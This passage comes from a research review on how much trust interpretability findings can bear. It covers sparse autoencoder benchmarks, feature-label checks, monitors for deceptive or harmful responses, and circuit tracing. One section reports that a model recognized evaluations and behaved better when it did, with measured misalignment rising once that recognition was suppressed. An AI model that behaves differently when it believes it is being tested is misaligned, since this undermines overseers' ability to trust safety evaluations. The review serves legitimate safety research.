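In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for the whole field. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model, because outperforming another interpretability method may mean little if a better prompt outperforms both. Their checklist also includes defining a goal and an audience, so it overlaps with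 a context-of-use statement.

#### When a measured gain is enough

For some decisions, a good experiment would make a formal statement almost unnecessary. Suppose a safety team has 40 hours to search transcripts that contain 100 known problems. Reviewers who follow a tool's suggestions find 60, and equally skilled reviewers who use keyword search find 35. If the team's next job is to search similar transcripts, it has a good reason to use the tool, whether or not its feature labels are accurate.

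The experiment also captures failures that separate tests could miss. The tool might be accurate but so slow or confusing that reviewers waste time and find fewer problems. Filling in a template would add little beyond a record of the conditions under which the gain occurred, but that record is worth keeping because the team may later use the tool on a different model or give it to less experienced reviewers.

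#### When the proxy differs from the decision

A proxy task can mislead people when there are several possible explanations for success on it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, a feature that responds to awkward phrasing might detect every staged lie in a test set because the writers rushed. It would easily beat keyword search on that test set, then fail on a model that lies fluently.

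Nanda and colleagues' own leading example shows how much the intended conclusion matters. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with recognizing a test. This partly suppressed that recognition, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

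That result is a good reason to distrust the original 0%, provided the steering didn't cause the bad behavior in some way other than reducing the model's recognition that it was being tested. It is much weaker evidence that the model will misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use. The model may still have recognized some of the tests, and the test scenarios may lead to misbehavior more or less often than the situations users create. The experiment can therefore justify more testing, but it doesn't give the company a reliable estimate of the risk after release.

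A tool can also beat a baseline and still not be good enough for its intended use. A detector that catches 60% of flawed models is a big improvement on one that catches 40%, but both fall well short of the 91% sensitivity required in the previous section's calculation, which assumed that releasing a flawed model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

A tool can also perform worse than the alternative and still be worth using. Suppose a language model that reads transcripts catches 80 of 100 deceptive ones, while an interpretability tool catches only 50. If 15 of those 50 are among the 20 that the language model missed, using both would catch 95. The developer should compare the language model alone with the two together, and count the extra false alarms. The developer would know to run that comparison only if it had already specified how the tool would be used alongside other evidence.

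Lan and colleagues answer the appeal to practical results similarly. To show that a steering method works, someone has to define what working means and check that the benchmark resembles the situations in which people will rely on the method.

This approach may also harm research. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a short blog post, Yogesh argues that improving a metric and understanding a model are separate achievements, and that researchers who pursue both will gradually come to choose which work to continue based on the metric. A measured gain would still be just as useful to the safety team searching transcripts, but the field could have fewer explanations of when such gains will last.

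### Waiting for better methods

One argument for waiting is that validation takes effort that may be wasted. A company might spend months measuring a detector's error rates, only for a better method to replace the detector before anyone has relied on it. Standards written around today's methods could also discourage researchers from trying different ones. And a formal statement might make weak evidence seem more authoritative, since many readers will remember that a tool went through some process but forget the narrow use it covered.

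Few people seem to have defended the full position in print, and its critics usually state it in order to answer it. Two reader comments on Nanda and colleagues' post come close. One commenter argues that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which "are often driven by open-ended curiosity". Another has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of an earlier list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. Neither is quite asking people to wait, since the first wants more ambitious science and the second has little faith in the approach. Orgad and colleagues report a related argument from the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

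Lan and colleagues argue that it is not too early for standards, because early drafts will expose disagreements and practical needs, and a larger, more varied field would be harder to organize later. They answer the objection that the field changes too fast by arguing that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming practices have outlived particular software tools.

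The second reply works better for advice about methods than for evidence about a particular tool. The advice to test a result on prompts that weren't used to find it will probably still be sound in five years, but the measured sensitivity of one deception feature could be out of date as soon as the developer trains a new model. Lan and colleagues also concede a lot to the other side by saying that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

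Waiting also has a drawback, because companies will keep making decisions in the meantime. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of AI systems before competition pushes companies to deploy very powerful ones. Nanda's view supports giving current findings little weight in the most serious decisions. It is also a reason not to postpone the question of evidence until the methods mature, since they may not mature in time.

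Companies already use these tools. Anthropic ran its steering experiment as part of a pre-release audit. If outsiders refuse to discuss standards until the tools are better, developers will probably keep using them and decide for themselves what the results mean.

A context-of-use statement can accommodate most of the good reasons for waiting. It could allow researchers to use a feature to suggest experiments but rule out citing it in support of releasing a model. This would discount the finding only where a mistake would be dangerous.

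### Where the views conflict

#### Whether some minimum applies to every use

Sanchez and Yu, Lee and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues want requirements that apply regardless of the use. The best candidate is comparison with a scrambled model, which the lowest level of reliance already requires. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically generated feature labels can score well even on random structure. Someone who cares only about task results should want this comparison too, because a scrambled model is another baseline, and a tool that can't beat it contributes nothing.

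Agreement is less likely on anything more demanding. Sanchez and Yu want to see a method succeed on dozens of varied tasks. That would be valuable for a method that many companies will apply to many models, but for a monitor that will be used on one chatbot, the money would probably be better spent on realistic tests of that chatbot.

#### Whether evidence for one use supports another

A method can do well on a high tier without mastering the lower ones, although a framework of tiers suggests otherwise. GCT is robust on the highest tier and only partial on the other four. Under the more exact equivalence classes of Joshi and colleagues, evidence for a harder task carries over to an easier one. If researchers have isolated sentiment from topic well enough to edit one without the other, they have also done enough to classify sentiment.

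Error rates carry over less reliably from one use to another. Perfectly isolating a feature for honesty would not show how often it stays inactive while the model deceives someone, because the model might deceive through a mechanism that doesn't involve the feature. Developers can reuse evidence about what a feature represents, but they need new measurements when the mix of inputs changes or when a miss would be more or less harmful.

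#### Whether high-stakes uses have a reference outcome

Every approach except waiting eventually requires a known answer to check the tool against. Biologists could test iRF's suggestions in a laboratory, and neuroscientists could test GCT's on people in a scanner. Interpretability researchers can test their tools on small networks built to have a known mechanism, such as the 86 partly synthetic transformers in InterpBench, which Lan and colleagues mention. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success on them is weak evidence that it would detect a large model hiding its intentions.

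That would require examples of the behavior researchers fear, produced in a way that resembles how it would arise on its own. Orgad and colleagues say that using interpretability to verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms remains largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Without convincing examples, researchers can't measure a detector's sensitivity to the deception that matters most. Neither a common standard nor a proxy task could supply that measurement. An honest context-of-use statement would have to list the sensitivity as unknown, which for a release claim leads to the same decision as waiting.

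## What sparse dictionaries can be relied on to do

Less serious uses often have a reference outcome. A researcher can check whether a feature picks out text about baseball, or whether amplifying it makes a model write about baseball. Since 2025, several teams have run large comparisons of this kind, and sparse dictionaries have done well in some uses and badly in others. These results are a good test of whether evidence for one use supports another.

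### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, think the pattern depends on whether people know the concept in advance. They sort the published results this way:

| Task | Typical question | Concept known in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this the name of a basketball player? | Yes | Simple classifiers do better |
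| Steering | Can we make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge? | Yes | Prompting and fine-tuning do better |
| Unlearning | Can we remove the model's knowledge of biosecurity? | Yes | Other methods do better |
| Hypothesis generation | Which concepts predict how much engagement a headline gets? | No | More confirmed hypotheses than rival methods |
| Explaining an output | What does the model represent after writing the first line of a poem? | No | Features suggest that it plans the next rhyme, and interventions support this |

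In the headline study, an example of discovery, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. They selected the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model label them. Each label became a testable hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model for ideas or using older methods based on word counts, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people wrote the headline study and the position paper, so they have a stake in the distinction.

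Another team used a similar method to compare two sizes of the same language model. It found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for.

Peng and colleagues give a plausible reason for the poor detection results. The encoder computes its features from the activation vector, so the features can't contain information about a concept that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some. A classifier trained directly on the vector therefore has an advantage. But someone has to name the concept before training the classifier, so this method doesn't help a person who is looking for ideas.

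Discovery also tolerates unreliable features, because researchers can test each hypothesis afterward. In detection, an unreliable feature gives wrong answers directly.

This argument applies to false leads but not to omissions. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the concept never appears among the hypotheses, and testing the others won't reveal the gap. That hardly matters to someone who wants a few good ideas about headlines. But one use Peng and colleagues propose is finding out what undesirable behaviors language models exhibit. An auditor who treated the resulting list as complete would be relying on the dictionary to show that other such behaviors are absent, which the headline results don't support.

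### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and took the activations at the last token. They compared classifiers trained on those activations with classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

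One experiment imitated a practitioner by picking whichever method did best on validation data and measuring its performance on separate test data, with and without dictionary classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked a dictionary classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when dictionary classifiers were excluded.

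Dictionaries gave no average advantage when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help more in such difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful features might keep a classifier from learning the wrong pattern. They also tested eight tasks on altered text, such as translations, and ordinary logistic regression usually did better.

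How often dictionary classifiers beat the baseline depended heavily on the baseline's strength. When both sides used only the last token, dictionary classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the dictionary classifiers could use every token, they won on 19.6%. Giving the baseline a good way to use every token reduced this to 8.7%. An earlier report by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for dictionaries, but it covered one dataset and may have used too weak a baseline.

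*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering. Its 500 concepts came from the published feature labels of dictionaries for two Gemma models. For detection, a language model wrote texts that contained each concept, along with difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

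| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means: subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
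| LoRA: fine-tune a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |

Using labeled examples to choose the feature closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the published labels and the linear probe. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore came from choosing the wrong feature, not from a lack of information in the dictionary. However, anyone with labeled examples can train a probe, which takes little compute and did slightly better. A dictionary's main attraction is that it needs no labeled examples, but it did much worse without them.

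The high scores in the table may not hold for natural text. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which suggests that the generated texts contained obvious clues. The ranking of the methods changed little when Wu and colleagues reduced the concept to about 1% of texts, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the scores.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results on practical tasks and gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues describe this decision as a response to comparisons like these two.

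Kantamneni and colleagues also made one discovery of the kind Peng and colleagues have in mind. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The researchers read the mismatched sentences and found that many were indeed ungrammatical. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them.

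Logistic regression later led to the same suspicion, so the dictionary wasn't necessary. But the single dictionary feature was more accurate than the classifier on the mislabeled sentences, perhaps because the classifier had learned from the bad labels. These results modestly support using dictionaries for discovery, and they show that discovery needs baselines too.

### Steering a model toward a concept

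In the steering test, Wu and colleagues gave the model an ordinary instruction while pushing its activations toward a concept. A language model then gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentioned the concept scored zero.

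Prompting scored 0.894 and dictionary features scored 0.165. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, so prompting for a concept is a hard baseline to beat. It is still the right baseline for a developer who can write a prompt.

The linear probe is the clearest case in which evidence for one use does not support another. It was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labeled examples to choose a dictionary feature also greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

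*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports the most favorable later result. Jørgensen and Hansen thought better labels would improve steering. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the features that were often active in posts with the tag and rarely active in others, then kept the 50 best matches. They also dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. Steering with the remaining features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA in several forums but stayed below prompting.

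This comparison somewhat favors the dictionaries. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and the Stack Exchange tags were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Keeping the 50 best matches helps a researcher who wants to show that some features work, but a developer usually needs one particular concept, which may not be among them. However, dropping the filter for effects on output made only a modest difference, so good labels seem to account for much of the improvement.

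The weakness that Peng and colleagues identified therefore comes partly from the labels, and better labels may reduce it further. However, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

A dictionary can score well on these tests without having found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They configured four types of autoencoder with the correct number of directions and the number active at a time.

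In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were much more common than others. All four autoencoders captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of which were common ones. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 43%.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for Gemma-2-2B. They trained dictionaries in which some part was kept at or near its random starting values. If a benchmark measures what a dictionary has learned, fully trained dictionaries should score much higher on it than these. The table gives the results for one common type of autoencoder.

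| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random dictionary | What stayed random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | Feature directions, approximately |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | Feature directions, approximately |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | Feature directions, exactly |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | Feature directions, approximately |

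No single random baseline did as well as full training on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong. In their main comparisons, full training was significantly better in all 30 tests of variation captured, 21 of 30 tests of detection and 20 of 30 tests of changing facts.

Some of the baselines were also less random than they sound. The "approximately" random feature directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could still change them a fair amount. A direction of length 1 can meet this requirement and still have a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction.

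Even so, a dictionary's scores should be compared with the baselines. A label accuracy of 0.90 is much less impressive if a dictionary whose directions had to stay fairly close to random ones gets 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

These results affect some kinds of discovery more than others. A researcher who uses a dictionary to suggest hypotheses about headlines can test each one against the headlines, so the dictionary's features don't need to belong to any model. They do need to belong to the model if the goal is to learn which concepts it uses, and the headline study provides very little evidence that they do.

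### Why a feature's label needs its own check

A feature's label is a claim about what its activation measures, and either can be right when the other is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

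Another label was accurate but too broad. The feature for "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text and only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It responded mostly to the English words for a living room and not at all to the French phrase.

The usual automatic check can miss such problems. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model reads up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description of the feature. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. If all the passages are in English, a description that fails in French can get a perfect score.

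A better check uses texts that people have labeled independently, drawn from the setting where the team will use the feature. It measures precision, the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept, and recall, also called sensitivity. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, a feature that does well on only one measure probably represents something broader or narrower than its label. The living-room feature would have high precision and low recall on a mixture of English and French texts.

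Steering can provide further evidence for a feature's label. If amplifying a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset. But this is evidence of the feature's effect on the output. A team that wants to detect baseball still needs to know what activates the feature, and AxBench showed that what activates a feature can differ from what it does to the output.

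### Three illustrative context-of-use statements

The statements below are illustrations that condense the template into one sentence each. A real statement would also specify the exact model, dictionary and layer.

All three require a retraining check. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites evidence that dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if they start from different random values. The team should therefore train a second dictionary from a new starting point and report whether the finding recurs. A failure to recur matters less for a monitor that keeps one fixed dictionary than for a claim about the model's own concepts.

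They also require a rare-concept check, in which the team lists concepts that the model can demonstrably use, from common to rare, and reports how many have a matching feature. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had matching ones for only about 60% of them.

Training dictionaries on narrower text may help with rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these captured roughly 15% to 20% more of the variation than general dictionaries of comparable size. This is encouraging, but Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that a dictionary can capture most of the variation while missing most of the rare concepts, so a team with a medical dictionary would still need to run the check.

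#### Proposing hypotheses

An illustrative context-of-use statement is "to suggest concepts that may affect how much engagement news headlines get, for a researcher who will test every suggestion on new headlines."

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analytical validation | The feature responds consistently to headlines that say the same thing in different words |
| Outcome validation | The concept predicts engagement on new headlines, with people judging which headlines contain it |
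| Baseline to beat | A language model asked for hypotheses, a topic model, and a partly random dictionary |
| Disqualifying result | A baseline produces as many confirmed hypotheses from the same number of tests |

The team has to allow for the number of hypotheses it tests. If it tests 50 useless ones at the usual 5% level, two or three will probably pass by chance.

The same approach can produce hypotheses about a model's behavior. Suppose a feature suggests that a model screening job applications favors people who mention a sport. The team can add or remove the sport in otherwise identical applications and see whether the decisions change. This tests the hypothesis directly, so the test is valid whether or not the feature is part of the model's reasoning.

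Current evidence supports this use best. The headline study already meets most of the outcome requirement, although Peng and colleagues do not list a partly random dictionary among the rival methods. If such a dictionary did equally well, researchers could still use the hypotheses, but they would have no reason to train a dictionary fully.

#### Flagging transcripts for human review

> In an illustrative context of use, the tool selects which of a chatbot's transcripts a trained reviewer will read for signs of fraud, and the reviewer also reads a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag.

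| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analytical validation | Flags stay the same when the team changes irrelevant details, such as punctuation or length |
| Outcome validation | Reviewers find more fraud per hour in transcripts like those they will actually read |
| Baseline to beat | Keyword search, a language model that reads transcripts, and a linear probe trained on the same labeled examples |
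| Disqualifying result | Adding the feature to the best baseline finds no more fraud in the same reviewing time |

A feature can easily score well on a task by responding to irrelevant details. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a period more often than the human texts, which more often ended in a space.

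The usefulness of the flags also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the team runs it on 10,000 transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts involve fraud, the tool flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so 90 of its 189 flags are right.

| Prevalence of fraud | Fraudulent transcripts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
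|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 on average | 100 | 0.9% |

At the lower prevalence, fewer than 1 in 100 flags are right, even though the tool's error rates haven't changed. A team that tested it on equal numbers of fraudulent and innocent transcripts would find that 99% of the flags were right, and could badly misjudge how it would perform in use.

The tool could still be very useful to a reviewer. With fraud at 1%, a reviewer would find about 90 cases by reading the 189 flagged transcripts, but only about 2 by reading 189 at random. With fraud at 0.01%, reading the 101 or so flagged transcripts gives a 90% chance of finding the one fraudulent transcript, compared with about 1% for reading the same number at random.

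The harder requirement is to outperform other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from adding dictionary classifiers to a good set of ordinary ones. A team might find a benefit on its own transcripts, but it should expect to have to demonstrate it.

#### Monitoring a known harmful concept

One example of a context-of-use statement is "to automatically hold a chatbot's response for human review when it appears to contain instructions for making a weapon."

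| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analytical validation | At a fixed cutoff, the alarm responds the same way to the same instructions in different wordings and languages |
| Outcome validation | Sensitivity and specificity on realistic responses, including attempts to evade the monitor |
| Baseline to beat | A linear probe and a language model that reads the responses, at the same false alarm rate |
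| Disqualifying result | A baseline catches more harmful responses and the feature catches none that it misses, or the feature fails in a language that users write in |

False alarms matter more here because the monitor interrupts users before anyone has checked its flags. With the error rates from the fraud example and a prevalence of 1%, withholding a response is worthwhile if missing a harmful response is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.01%, missing one has to be more than 111 times as bad. Missing weapons instructions may well be that bad, but this threshold would rule out using the same monitor for many lesser harms.

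A developer could instead ask that about half of the monitor's alarms be correct at the lower prevalence. With 90% sensitivity, this would require a specificity of about 99.991%. To be 95% confident that the monitor is this specific, the developer would have to run it on about 33,000 harmless responses without a false alarm. Harmless responses are easy to collect, but realistic harmful ones are much scarcer, so the sensitivity will usually be less certain.

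Linear probes set a demanding standard for dictionary features. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It also cites a negative result for automatically labeled dictionary features on deception. Probes may perform worse outside staged scenarios, but a dictionary feature would have to pass the same test before anyone could claim that it performs better there.

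A feature's published label is not currently enough to support using the feature to monitor for harmful responses. The developer would need labeled examples of harmful responses to measure the monitor's sensitivity, and with more examples, the developer could train a probe instead. The best remaining argument for the feature would be that it catches some harmful responses that the probe misses.

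## What circuit tracing can be relied on to show

A feature can detect a concept well and still play no part in the model's answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to find out which features do play a part, but each attribution graph covers only one prompt. A graph and good intervention tests can support a claim about that prompt, such as "the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas." Support for broader claims, whether about a family of prompts ("the model answers such questions by identifying the state first") or the model as a whole ("the model reasons in steps"), depends heavily on how the researchers chose their prompts.

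### What the 2025 papers measured

Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described and tested the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the methods paper, researchers tested the sparse stand-in without the corrections that make it match the original model on a given prompt. The largest stand-in for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The researchers don't report a figure for Haiku, whose stand-in had nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7% versus 11.5%).

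Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they turned off each feature, one at a time, and measured how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

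The stand-in model becomes less reliable farther from the intervention. The same change to the stand-in and the original model produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over subsequent layers. A claim about a long chain of features therefore needs more testing than a claim about a short one.

Some explanations are missing from the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss when an answer depended on one feature suppressing another.

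Circuit tracing can also fail on unusual prompts. In one test, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample.

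### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify Texas and then recall its capital, or have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before running any interventions. In their graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then promote "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

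| Intervention | Change the graph predicts | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, while "say a capital" stays about the same | As predicted, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, while "Texas" stays about the same | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model becomes less likely to name a capital | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
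| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model names California's capital | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Not all of these results are equally strong evidence. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives an input of 10, with 6 from "Dallas" features, 3 from "state" features and 1 from an error node. Reversing the "Dallas" activations changes the total to −6 + 3 + 1 = −2, so the "Texas" feature turns off. With attention held fixed, the same arithmetic applies to the direct connection in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments almost have to confirm direct effects of this kind, so the weakening of "Texas" is poor evidence for the graph.

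The change in the final answer is much better evidence, because the original model's later layers produced that answer and might not have responded to the intervention as the graph predicted.

The California swap is the most informative test. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. If Haiku had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should have made little difference. Instead, the answer changed, which supports the claim that Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt depends partly on a representation of the state.

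Replacing a model's "Texas" features with "California" features can change its completion of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This shows that the features affect the answer, but not that the answer depends entirely on them, because a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" may also contribute. The "California" features might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in the prompt "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the features represent the state, the model should answer "Los Angeles". If it still answers "Sacramento", the features may just promote the name of the capital.

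The strength of an intervention also affects what it can show. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject some replacement features more strongly, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. A strong enough intervention may show what the model can be made to do without showing what it normally does.

#### Testing more cities

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the two-step explanation in Gemma-2-2B on 100 prompts, 50 with a US state as the middle step and 50 with a country. They had a language model label the features and sort them into groups, and it produced a group for the correct middle step on 97 of the prompts. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made the correct answer more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had originally answered incorrectly.

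This is much better evidence for a claim about a family of prompts than the Dallas graph alone. But the language model that grouped the features had access to each prompt, which may have biased it toward forming a "Texas" group when a prompt mentioned Dallas. The interventions make it unlikely that the groups were meaningless. They show that the middle step contributes to the answers, but that contribution could be small if the traced model also has a shortcut that bypasses the step.

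### Better tools and a way for graphs to skip steps

Other researchers can now repeat this kind of work on open models. During a fellowship at Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski built *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds software for training cross-layer transcoders. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have collaborated on replications and extensions. Outsiders still can't repeat the Haiku experiments, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights.

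The stand-ins have improved somewhat. One common measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features rather than from error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a stand-in whose layers shared a budget of active features scored 0.617 on 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for one whose layers each had their own budget.

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the right steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose workings the researchers set by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and whether exactly one of c and d is true. Its second layer checks whether both conditions hold.

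A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, so a graph built from it would have had no reconstruction error. But it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features mapped the inputs directly to the final answer, as if the network had used a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered both steps of the computation.

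The sparsity penalty helps explain this failure, because the penalty on each feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Training therefore favors early features that write to many layers, even when the original model computes something new in those layers.

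The same thing may happen in real language models. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT software license, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". A graph of this recitation from per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up license. A cross-layer graph of the original recitation had no such features and made it look like pure memorization.

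Nobody knows Gemma's full mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph might be right about this case. But the interventions show that the verb features can affect the output, so an account that leaves them out is probably incomplete.

The same failure may explain the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph. They may be a real shortcut in Haiku, or the cross-layer transcoder may have compressed some of the two-step route into one step. The swap experiment supports the intermediate "Texas" step, but the shortcut needs a separate test. More generally, the absence of a middle step from a cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

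Per-layer transcoders aren't a complete solution, because they can leave more unexplained than a cross-layer transcoder. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the replacement score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with a cross-layer one. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces through the model's own neurons instead of a trained stand-in, and labels groups of neurons automatically. It still treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed, so its graphs also need intervention tests. If all three methods show the same middle step, that step is less likely to be an artifact of one kind of transcoder.

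### Why the clearest graphs are a biased sample

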